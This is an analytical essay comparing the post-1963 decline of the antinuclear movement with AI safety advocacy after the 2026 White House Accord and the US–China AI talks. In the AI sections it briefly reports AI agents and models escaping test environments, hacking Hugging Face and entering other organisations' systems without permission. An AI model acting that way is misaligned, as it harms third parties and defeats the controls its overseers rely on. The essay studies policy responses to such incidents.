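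The change in the Soviet Union was probably the most important cause of the large reductions. Williams argues, in a paper published by the Livermore weapons laboratory, that nuclear cuts have depended on better relations between the powers. The paper is more sympathetic to governments than Wittner is, but the history of the American stockpile supports its argument. The stockpile shrank by 88 percent between 1967 and 2023, and about two thirds of that reduction came after 1989, when even Wittner says popular pressure was waning. Wittner replies that Gorbachev was a convert to the movement's ideas who met its leaders and often took their advice. Gorbachev said as much, but he also had a failing economy and an expensive arms race, and nobody can separate these motives with much confidence.

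### What a comparison of periods can show

| Period | Protest against nuclear weapons | Relations between the superpowers | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–63 | Large | Crises, then a thaw | Testing moratorium; Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1964–79 | Small, except over ABMs | Mostly improving until the late 1970s | Non-Proliferation Treaty; SALT I; ABM Treaty; 150-kiloton limit |
| 1980–84 | Largest | Very bad | No new agreement |
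| 1985–91 | Shrinking | Improving quickly | 1987 missile treaty; first treaty to cut long-range weapons |
| 1992–96 | Small and focused on testing | Good | US moratorium; comprehensive test ban signed |

Protest and arms control can move in opposite directions even if protest helps, because tension between the superpowers leads more people to protest and also makes governments less willing to sign anything. When relations improve, treaties become easier and people stop protesting. The largest movement coincided with the years of fewest agreements, but this does not show that protest prevents them. Protest's effects may also arrive years late, as they did with Reagan's offer on missiles in Europe.

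Mass pressure was neither necessary nor sufficient for arms control. Governments signed important treaties without it, and the Freeze campaign had mass support but did not win a freeze.

Comparing weapons within the same period is more informative because relations between the superpowers were the same for all of them. Between 1969 and 1972, Americans protested against ABMs but hardly at all against MIRVs, and the superpowers tightly limited ABMs but placed no limits on MIRVs. In the early 1990s, American campaigners concentrated on testing, and Congress overruled the president on that issue. These are only two cases, and other differences contributed. For instance, ABMs were expensive and of doubtful use, while MIRVs were cheap and worked. But both cases suggest that pressure had the most effect when people opposed a specific program that Congress could refuse to fund.

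The fourth premise is therefore plausible for nuclear testing and particular weapons, but weak for the arms race as a whole. If the campaign of 1963 had continued at full strength, the United States might have accepted a limit on underground tests years before 1974, or hesitated longer over MIRVs. American protesters could not put comparable pressure on Soviet leaders, whose arsenal grew the most.

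### The end of New START and the dispute over testing

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, New START, expired in February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, with inspections to check the count, though Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Russia offered to keep observing the main limits and the United States declined, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. In *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), Lewis and Stein mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that has also passed.

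President Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. China has little reason to accept equal treatment, because it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, by the estimates in Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The three presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they gave no time frame and did not mention negotiations on a treaty to reduce weapons. In a small sign of movement, Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

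The moratorium on testing is also in doubt. In autumn 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy does the testing, not the Pentagon, and that some people thought Trump meant testing missiles rather than setting off nuclear explosions. The energy secretary said the government was not planning nuclear explosions "at this time." Vladimir Putin said Russia would test if the United States did.

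In 2026 the US government accused China of setting off a secret nuclear explosion in June 2020 with a force of ten tons of TNT. The experts who met in Geneva in 1958 had hoped to detect most underground explosions down to five kilotons, which is 500 times larger. Detection has improved greatly since then, but an explosion of ten tons is near the limit of what it can confirm or rule out. *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, describes the seismic data as inconclusive. Short-notice inspections could help, but they can't begin until the 1996 test ban treaty takes effect, and nine countries that must ratify it first, including the United States, have not done so.

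The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, argued at the United Nations in October that the treaty's monitoring system cannot verify a ban on explosions of every size. Kimball, by contrast, wants the nuclear powers to agree on extra monitoring at their test sites. Some technical work continues. On September 30, the National Nuclear Security Administration (2026), which maintains American warheads, set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear ones.

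Resuming tests might also do the United States more harm than good, since it has already exploded more devices than all other countries combined. The experts Losey (2025) consulted agreed that other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. But the law that campaigners won in 1992 no longer prevents testing, because it made an exception if another country tested, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all done so. The moratorium now depends on the president and on Congress, which controls the funding. Cortright estimates that preparing the Nevada site for a test could take 18 months or more, which would give opponents time to organize.

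## Whether agreements on AI would quiet the public in the same way

One treaty is not enough to establish a rule, and the Nuclear Freeze lost momentum without any treaty. But what happened in the United States after 1963 suggests that an agreement is most likely to quiet a movement under four conditions:

1. The agreement removes the harm that people notice most.
2. Leaders present it as progress.
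3. The more dangerous activity continues out of sight.
4. Another issue competes for activists' time.

In autumn 2026 the US government made two agreements about artificial intelligence (AI), one with six American companies and the other with China. Both touch on the main fear of AI safety advocates, that companies will build systems people cannot control.

### The White House Accord

By September 2026 the public had already heard of AI systems escaping control on a small scale. That summer, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked the company Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI was running, as Aguirre (2026) recalls in *Statement*. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta disclosed a similar incident, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants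 Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

People inside the companies were also warning of the dangers. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher resigned in protest in September, and that a senior safety researcher there put the chance that AI would "kill all humans" within a decade at 10 percent. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they were slowing development, but they could reverse that decision at any time, just as governments could end the 1958 testing moratorium.

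On September 29, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The two-page document describes four layers of control but originally gave no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some dates at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force.

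| Layer | What each company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure they do not hack other systems | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
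| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
| Board committee | Receive the reports and oversee the response | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The Accord is voluntary. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that it creates no new legal requirements and that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A moral commitment may depend on who made it, and Jensen Huang, who signed for Nvidia, is no longer its chief executive.

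Critics concentrated on how much the companies can decide for themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that they remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the Accord doesn't define who may conduct an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both comply even if their audits differed greatly in quality, and one might hire a firm that had helped design the controls being audited. Desai's company sells such assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the Accord does leave these questions open.

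Desai still considers the Accord encouraging, because AI companies had mostly evaluated their own technology until then. Supporters hoped it would reassure people. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed at the White House the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. The Accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law.

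Advocates had asked for much more than the Accord provides. Five days before the signing, Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called for licenses before companies develop or release AI systems, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities. The Accord contains none of these. In 1963 SANE got an end to open-air tests, which was at least a large part of what it wanted. AI advocates have less reason to think they have won, so their supporters are less likely to be satisfied with the Accord and stop campaigning.

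### What people would notice

The Accord addresses the incidents that made news in 2026, which are the closest thing AI safety has to fallout. If the controls prevent models from hacking other systems, people will hear fewer stories about AI escaping its makers. But the Partial Test Ban Treaty ended the superpowers' open-air tests, while the Accord does not require the companies to stop anything. If a model escapes again after the auditors have started work, the Accord could make people more alarmed, because they would see that the new controls had failed.

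Many people also worry about AI for reasons unrelated to escapes. Team Human, a campaign led by popular online video creators, demands a global slowdown of AI. Its website, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, mentions scams, fake videos, artists competing with copies of themselves, children growing up with algorithms, surveillance and human extinction. Of the three creators it quotes on why they signed, one mentions the July hacking incident, another the environment and critical thinking, and the third misinformation. The Accord responds only to the first of these concerns. The quotations show that people can support the same demand for different reasons, though the campaign selected them and three are too few to represent its supporters.

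Leaders have presented the agreements as progress. After the December meeting, the White House also announced that recent AI discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. People may not believe such statements. Polls after the 1963 treaty showed little sign that ordinary Americans felt safer.

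Reassuring the public may be even harder now than in 1963 because some of the industry's leaders are asking for restraint, which the directors of weapons programs were not doing then. Team Human says that the heads of all four leading AI companies have called for a slowdown, and that more than 1,300 of their employees have asked the government to make one possible.

But Meyer's theory suggests that supporters can leave a movement without feeling safe, as long as the authorities seem able to handle the problem. A task force, outside auditors and board committees might give that impression even if the audits find little.

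### Underground tests and models kept inside companies

After 1963 the superpowers kept improving their warheads through underground tests, which few people noticed. AI companies can similarly train a powerful model and use it for their own research without releasing it, so that the public sees only weaker products.

An AI company that expects trouble from a government review might postpone releasing a model and keep using it internally in the meantime. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by imposing export controls. It then worked with Anthropic to improve the models' security before they became available again.

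On paper the Accord is stricter about hidden activity than the 1963 treaty was. The Accord calls for controls during training as well as deployment, so a company should apply them before it releases a model. But outsiders may not find out whether it has, because the auditors report to a committee of the company's board and the Accord sets no standard for what they must examine.

Some of the government's own work on AI safety is also not public. In August 2026 the White House declined to publish a voluntary framework for evaluating models, which it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In 1963, by contrast, anyone could read the treaty and Kennedy's letter about the safeguards.

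Hidden AI work is harder to detect than a large underground explosion, which foreign seismometers can record. Training a powerful model takes many specialized chips and a lot of electricity, but ordinary computing uses those too. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, Eoin McNamara (2024) suggests that governments could track the chips much as they track weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. That would help them find out who could train a large model, but not what the model could do once trained. Similarly, satellites in 1972 could count missile launchers but not the warheads inside.

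However, internal AI work can affect outsiders more directly than most underground tests did. In the 2026 incidents, models that were being tested reached other organizations' computers. AI companies also need revenue, so they have a reason to release much of what they build. But the public learned of many incidents from the companies themselves, and a company could keep a future incident quiet if the victim did not notice it.

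A hidden model might also increase the danger faster than a hidden explosion. Weapons designers needed years to turn test results into new missiles. An AI model can start helping researchers build its successor as soon as it is good enough, a process called recursive self-improvement, which Aguirre wants governments to halt. If most of that work happened inside companies, people could lose interest while the technology was advancing especially quickly.

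### Competition from other issues

A war could again draw attention away from the movement. The United States has been in conflict with Iran, and in late September ABC News reported an Iranian threat to target American ships if fighting resumed. But to weaken AI safety advocacy as Vietnam weakened the anti-nuclear movement, a war would have to engage many of the same people. Many people worried about AI are parents, artists or engineers with no particular connection to the peace movement.

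AI's other harms may compete more strongly for campaigners' attention. A campaigner who wants to prevent human extinction may spend all year opposing fake videos or a local data center because those problems are easier to explain. The public would then see plenty of AI activism, even if few people were still working on the danger the movement's founders cared about most.

### The talks with China

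A narrow agreement between the United States and China could look more impressive than the Accord, since advocates often say that neither country will slow down alone. The two governments have been moving toward such an agreement for several years. In November 2023 President Biden and President Xi reached what Eoin McNamara calls a "nebulous agreement" for more dialogue. In Lima a year later, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

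The Lima statement changed little in practice. Neither government had announced a plan to let a computer launch its missiles, and neither offered the other a way to verify compliance. The statement resembles the Cold War agreements that kept nuclear weapons out of places where the superpowers had little use for them. It was useful mainly because it gave later negotiators a principle that both governments had publicly accepted.

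When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to the nuclear hotline. The hotline is a better comparison than the test ban because it limited no weapons. The White House said that both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence," but the Chinese government still called the technology AI in its announcement.

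Officials left much undecided. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define what counts as an incident. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, warned against letting the dialogue drift toward "global governance." CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

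Trump was more enthusiastic, writing that "tremendous things will be happening" (*Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi*, 2026). Yet both leaders had rebuffed calls to slow AI development. About a week after the summit, The Star reported that Trump had rejected calls to cooperate with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that officials had not publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

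The Shenzhen meeting on November 19 produced a broader promise about military AI. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed to involve humans in "any military decisions" that AI makes, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. But in the same interview he spoke of requiring a human for "major military actions," which would leave out many smaller ones. Involving a human could also mean anything from choosing a target to merely approving a computer's choice. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

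The agreement might reassure people who are mainly afraid of "killer robots," one of the dangers on Team Human's list. Otherwise it seems less likely than the test ban to quiet the public. It does not remove a harm that people already notice, and the rivalry between the two countries remains obvious. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. The 1963 treaty, by contrast, came during a thaw, when people had other reasons to believe relations were improving.

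### The first ten weeks

The Accord is about ten weeks old, so it is too soon to judge whether it has lulled anyone. Ten weeks after the foreign ministers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, it had been in force for four days. Rabinowitch had not yet written about the public's changed mood, and the following spring's antinuclear marches had not yet taken place.

To detect a change, pollsters would need to ask the same question before and after September 29, 2026. Team Human cites a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, in which 68 percent supported a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. The group published the poll in September, so it can serve as a baseline but cannot show the Accord's effect.

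Similar support in a later poll would not prove that people were still paying attention, because Americans kept telling pollsters that they wanted limits on nuclear weapons throughout the quiet years. Regularly asking people to name the country's most important problem would be a better test, particularly if pollsters separated loss of control over AI from jobs, scams and other concerns. Each poll's interviews would also need to take place entirely before or entirely after the signing, since a poll published in October could easily include people who answered in September.

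Campaigners, at least, have not gone quiet. Team Human's creators have more than 300 million subscribers in total, although this counts many people more than once and few will have signed anything. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. After the US Senate elections in November, the Future of Life Institute declared that the "pro-human movement" was winning. A public statement against Anthropic also appeared that month, as did ballot measures on data centers, the large buildings that house AI's computers.

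This activity is evidence against an immediate collapse, but only weak evidence that the Accord has had no effect. Organizers plan campaigns months ahead and have an incentive to claim momentum. People can also vote against a data center because of noise or electricity bills without having an opinion on AI safety. In 1969, residents of American suburbs opposed nearby ABM sites for similarly local reasons, and their protests still affected national policy.

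### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Parents in 1963 could tell from measurements of strontium-90 in milk whether fallout was getting worse. Nobody has a comparable measurement of the risk of losing control over AI. A researcher's estimate that the risk is 10 percent is a personal judgment, and a count of AI incidents depends partly on what companies disclose.

Without a measurement of the danger, it is easier to reassure the public falsely, since Edelman's symbolic reassurance works best on vague worries. It is also harder to demonstrate real progress. Even if the Accord's controls worked very well, there would be no falling number to persuade people who were worried.

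Governments controlled nuclear weapons, but private companies develop most advanced AI. Eoin McNamara considers this an important limit on the nuclear comparison because commercial interests may conflict with safety. Private development also gives campaigners more ways to apply pressure, since companies need customers, investors and skilled employees, any of whom can object or leave. AI researchers have resigned and warned the public openly, whereas a weapons laboratory employee who revealed secret work in 1963 could have gone to prison.

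An agreement with a few companies also does not bind the others. Microsoft, Amazon and all Chinese companies stayed outside the Accord. McNamara adds that many AI technologies, unlike sophisticated nuclear weapons, are fairly easy to copy once someone has developed them. France and China kept testing in the atmosphere after 1963, which sustained protest in the Pacific. An incident at a company outside the Accord could likewise keep people worried, although signatories might cite it as evidence that the Accord works.

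AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons did. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect about 25 years after nuclear weapons arrived. AI companies release new models within months of each other, and each can bring new abilities or new accidents, so an agreement has less time to lull people before something else alarms them. But a short lull could do more damage. The antinuclear movement had time to recover in the late 1970s and still influence decisions about weapons. If AI develops as quickly as some researchers expect, a movement that lost even two or three years might return after companies had made the most important choices.

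One agreement is unlikely to satisfy everyone because AI poses many separate harms. Nuclear weapons were mainly a military matter, as McNamara observes, while AI affects nearly every part of society. The test ban could deal with fallout, but no single rule could deal with job losses, fake videos and uncontrollable systems. Governments could still make a series of smaller agreements, each satisfying one group and giving it a reason to leave the coalition.

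People encounter AI every day at school, at work and on their phones, whereas few Americans ever saw a nuclear weapon, so the public is unlikely to forget AI the way it forgot underground testing. But familiarity may make AI seem harmless. Someone who uses a helpful chatbot every morning might struggle to imagine a similar system escaping human control. Public concern about AI could therefore stay high for years while concern about its most extreme danger fades.

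## How advocates can keep going after an AI agreement

If an agreement on AI makes people lose interest in the worst dangers, advocates will need organizations that can last until interest returns. Several American antinuclear groups lasted through the 1960s and 1970s. Sociologists call such a period abeyance, when a movement survives as a few small organizations until conditions allow it to grow again.

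### How nuclear groups survived the quiet years

A declining movement "does not necessarily disappear," as Taylor and Crossley (2022) put it in *Abeyance*. The sociologist Verta Taylor developed this idea in a 1989 article about the National Woman's Party, which had campaigned for American women's right to vote. The party had about 60,000 members near the end of that campaign but only 1,400 by 1952. In Taylor's account, it survived because the remaining members were intensely committed, had known each other for years and mostly accepted a domineering leader. These traits also kept newcomers out. But when feminism revived in the 1960s, the party's experience and contacts were useful. Its members helped get a ban on sex discrimination in employment into the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and four of the ten people who signed the founding statement of the National Organization for Women belonged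 to the party.

The Federation of American Scientists, founded by veterans of the wartime bomb project, nearly disappeared. A program for one of its own award dinners credits the lawyer Daniel Singer and his wife with keeping it alive through the 1960s. The encyclopedia entry *Federation of American Scientists* puts its annual budget in 1969 at roughly $7,000. Americans were rallying against anti-ballistic missiles that year, but the federation had to rely on a mostly volunteer staff to recruit them as members.

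In 1970 the mathematician Jeremy Stone became president of the Federation of American Scientists and, according to Valley News, its first full-time employee in more than 20 years. He worked alone for five years and wrote a monthly newsletter. Membership grew by 450 percent between 1970 and 1974, while the wider public paid almost no attention to nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) says that Stone and a group of scientific colleagues did much to shape the 1972 ABM Treaty. But Stone had been working against missile defense since the early 1960s, so the federation deserves only part of the credit.

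The Council for a Livable World needed fewer supporters from the start. The physicist Leo Szilard toured universities in the winter of 1961–62, asking people to pledge 2 percent of their income to candidates who favored arms control. Lanouette and Grufman (2012) explain in *Leo Szilard and the Founding of Council for a Livable World* that treaties need the Senate's consent, every state has two senators, and a campaign costs much less in a thinly populated western state than in New York. Szilard thought the plan required 25,000 pledges, but he had about 400 by late February. The council went ahead anyway, and the first candidate it endorsed, George McGovern of South Dakota, won his Senate seat in 1962 by 597 votes, a margin small enough that even modest donations could have decided the result.

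Council for Livable World's *It’s our birthday! 30 facts you might not know about the Council* (2020) says the group has helped elect nearly 400 members of Congress and was key to the 1992 moratorium on nuclear testing. These are the group's own claims, and many of the candidates it endorsed would have won without it. Still, its method suited the years when the movement was quiet, because donors could keep giving without attending meetings or marches.

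Women Strike for Peace kept many of its activists but not its focus on the bomb. According to Robinson, it turned to Vietnam and later to a broad program of peace and human rights. One of its leaders, Bella Abzug, won a seat in Congress in 1970 and became a prominent advocate of women's rights. Some leaders never dropped the original goal. In 1988 Ethel Taylor, who had organized the 1961 strike in Philadelphia, was still calling for a comprehensive test ban, which she described as unfinished business.

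These groups preserved expertise, donor lists and friendships, but they could not apply mass pressure when it might have mattered, such as when President Carter's test ban talks stalled in 1978. Robinson, who has worked on disarmament for decades, regrets that the work became a professional niche and lost its sense of urgency. The Nuclear Freeze needed new organizers, although an older group, SANE, later helped it collect signatures.

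### Preparing for the day after the signing

Before 1963, SANE and the Student Peace Union both described a test ban as a first step, but naming the next demand in advance did not keep their supporters active. One reason is that the next demand, an end to underground tests, had little to do with anyone's daily life. AI advocates would need a second demand that people can picture, such as having outsiders test a powerful model before its maker starts using it internally. If they announce it early, opponents can attack the first agreement as the start of something bigger.

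A demand can also go out of date. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), the policy analyst Anton Leicht gives two examples, a pause at the level of GPT-4 and rules that apply above a fixed amount of training computation. A movement built around either would have had to change its demand within a few years, and members often see such changes as betrayal.

Review dates have a better record. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet every five years to review it, and in 1995 they also had to decide whether to extend it. Countries without nuclear weapons used that deadline to obtain a promise of a comprehensive test ban by 1996, and negotiators finished one on time. But the review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed statement, and the nuclear powers faced few consequences. An expiry date is riskier, since an agreement's limits may end with nothing to replace them,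 as New START's did in 2026. Advocates can also set their own review date by backing an agreement for one year and promising to publish a verdict at the end, though officials will care about the verdict only if they need the advocates' support.

Campaigners also need a measure of the danger that does not improve just because someone signs an agreement. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* publishes the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close its editors think the world is to catastrophe. In 1963 they moved it back from seven minutes to midnight to twelve, largely because of the test ban, so the clock reassured people just as they were losing interest. A yearly count of warheads and underground explosions would have been duller but more useful. For AI, advocates could track how often models break rules in standard tests, or how much of a company's research its models do. The company would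 control much of that information and could stop sharing it.

Leicht doubts that any available measure is good enough. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits and see whether fewer people die, but nobody can observe the risk of extinction going down. People can also give a number a meaning that scientists never gave it. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner recalls that people came to treat 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge. When 2024 became the first full year above it, the movement had to explain that it had not lost.

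Advocates need bargaining power to win dated commitments like those the military won in 1963. Szilard joked that threatening to withhold donations from members of Congress works as well as promising to make them. An AI group with that kind of influence could ask for a deadline for auditors to publish their findings, which the White House Accord lacks. If advocates insist on too much, a company or senator whose consent is essential may withdraw.

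Members also need to know when they have won something. Meyer writes that even the most influential movements usually ask for much more than they get, and he advises organizers to claim modest gains as victories. Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, declared that its protests had failed. Yet Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes research that credits the group with greatly raising the issue's profile, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. A movement that counts only its failures may give up while it is making progress. But if it celebrates, supporters may take that as permission to leave.

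Finally, a coalition that opposes several visible harms can survive an agreement that removes one of them. SANE had trouble recruiting once fallout declined because it had no equally vivid second issue. AI advocates have many other issues to campaign on. In a survey by Anthropic that the climate campaigner cites, 64 percent of people were concerned about job loss and only 27 percent about AI going rogue, the lowest figure on the list. On these figures, though, most people who joined such a coalition would do so for reasons other than rogue AI, and they might turn it toward goals its founders did not intend, much as Women Strike for Peace moved away from nuclear testing.

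### The dispute over a mass movement

For years AI safety advocates worked mainly through researchers, company employees and officials. Some of what they achieved did not last. President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and by late 2025 the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act.

PauseAI, which campaigns for an international treaty to halt development of the most advanced AI, concludes that good arguments are not enough. A legislator may privately agree with an expert's briefing and still do nothing, because companies lobby constantly and voters rarely raise the subject. PauseAI therefore wants to organize those voters before a crisis creates an opening. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that Congress will pass some kind of AI law anyway, and that whichever groups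 are organized will shape it. Carter's failed test ban talks support this view.

AI protests have drawn small crowds so far. A London march in February 2026 drew about 300 people, and a San Francisco protest the next month drew a couple of hundred at most. Online audiences are far larger. The nonprofit ControlAI paid a popular creator to make a video that got 1.6 million views, compared with about 8,000 for all the recent videos on the group's own channel (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But a movement that has to outlast an agreement needs people who will still come to meetings a year later, and watching a video doesn't commit anyone to that.

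Leicht thinks trying to build a mass movement would do more harm than good. Extinction is a hard subject to rally people around, so organizers would have to draw on anger about jobs, the environment or technology companies. Populist politicians could then take over the movement and push for popular laws that do little for safety.

Leicht also worries that organizing would discredit the support that already exists. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, partly because senators believed voters sincerely opposed it. If wealthy donors had visibly organized that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured. Extreme protesters could also damage the reputation of moderate experts. Research on other movements suggests radicals can help moderates, but only when the public can tell them apart, which is difficult if both depend on the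 same donors.

A firebombing in April 2026 supports the last concern. Someone threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and police arrested a man who, Transformer reports, had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack at once, but reporters still had a connection to write about. Defenders of mass organizing answer that climate activism grew enormously without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives, and that angry people are less dangerous when they have something constructive to do.

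The Nuclear Freeze suggests that a movement can survive accusations of manipulation. President Reagan at first suggested that the Soviet Union was manipulating Freeze supporters, but later told protesters, "I'm with you." But the Freeze had millions of supporters by then, and a movement that can gather only a few hundred people would find such accusations harder to survive.

Leicht recommends narrow groups with their own issues instead of a mass movement, such as Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Narrow groups would reduce the risk of a takeover, but a group that forms around one harm may dissolve once an agreement deals with it, as happened after the 1963 test ban.

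Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, looked for evidence in earlier protests against technologies. For each case he estimated how much protest had raised the chance of the outcome, by comparing its probability with and without the protests:

| Outcome | Added chance due to protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Britain's stricter emissions targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| End of a Harvard experiment in cooling the climate | 30–60 |
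| Europe's halt to approving new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan's shift toward arms control | 20–40 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| Nuclear treaties that followed the Freeze | 5–15 |
| Stricter international rules on ozone-destroying chemicals, 1990 | 1–10 |

Harrison's estimates are rough guesses. He spent only a few hours on each case, has taken part in AI protests himself, and warns that he may have missed important facts. He also chose cases in which somebody restrained a technology, so the table can't show how often protest fails. Even so, his estimates are higher for decisions that one government or university could make alone than for international agreements. The ABM protests, which targeted a single program, fit this pattern. PauseAI's treaty would be among the hardest goals for protesters to win, while a national rule on testing or a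 single company's project would be a more realistic target.

Harrison also found that opponents of genetically modified crops won mostly by talking about injustice and hardly mentioned risk. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a large movement, but it also supports Leicht's prediction that such a movement would not be mainly about extinction.

### Whether to support a weak agreement

Suppose the government and the leading AI companies propose a ban on tests in which AI agents can reach the internet. The ban would prevent most break-ins like those of 2026, but companies could still train models of any size and use them internally. Advocates who oppose the ban may help defeat the only restriction on offer, but if they praise it, they may help convince supporters that the problem is solved.

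Whether the ban is worth accepting depends on what the lost pressure would otherwise have achieved. If limits on training would be worth ten times as much as the ban, then the ban is worth accepting unless it lowers the chance of winning those limits by more than ten percentage points. An 8 percent chance cannot fall that far, so the ban would be worth accepting, but if the chance was 50 percent, refusing it might be wise. In 1963 the dispute over inspections made a comprehensive test ban unlikely, which is a good reason to think that SANE was right to support the partial one.

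Advocates must also decide what to say about the ban. The numbers in the table below are invented. The ban is worth 10 points, and limits on training are worth 100. If the ban fails, the chance of winning those limits within five years is 10 percent.

| Advocates' position | Chance that the ban passes | Chance of training limits if it passes | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise it without reservation | 80% | 4% | 13.2 |
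| Support it but press for training limits | 75% | 8% | 16.0 |
| Oppose it | 50% | 9% | 14.5 |

The top figure, 13.2 points, is the average of two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the ban passes, which has an 80 percent chance, it brings 10 points plus a 4 percent chance of 100 more, for an expected total of 14. If it fails, which has a 20 percent chance, there is still a 10 percent chance of 100 points, for an expected total of 10.

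Supporting the ban while asking for more scores highest in the table, but only on the assumption that it keeps up most of the pressure. If the chance of training limits were 5 percent instead of 8, the score would drop to 13.75, below the score for opposing the ban. This is a realistic worry, because in 1963 many campaigners backed the treaty while still asking for a comprehensive ban, and their supporters drifted away anyway.

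The answer also changes if the companies will sign regardless of what advocates say, as may happen with a voluntary agreement. Opposition then cannot defeat the ban, and opposition scores 19 points while conditional support scores 18. That one-point advantage could easily disappear if officials stopped listening to the critics.

Advocacy groups can take different positions on the same agreement. Meyer notes that SANE and the more radical Committee for Non-Violent Action deliberately divided the work, with SANE using conventional politics and the committee protesting outside it. One AI group could likewise negotiate and endorse the ban while another publicizes what the ban leaves out, as long as officials can tell the two groups apart.

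If the vote on this ban were close, an advocate could reasonably announce support for it and ask in the same statement for outside tests of models that companies use internally. The statement should set a date, perhaps a year away, for deciding whether to keep supporting the agreement. If nothing has happened by then, withdrawing support would give reporters a reason to write about training, which the ban itself would not do. The advocate should also set aside enough money to pay at least one person through several years of public indifference. The Federation of American Scientists began to recover only after it hired Stone.
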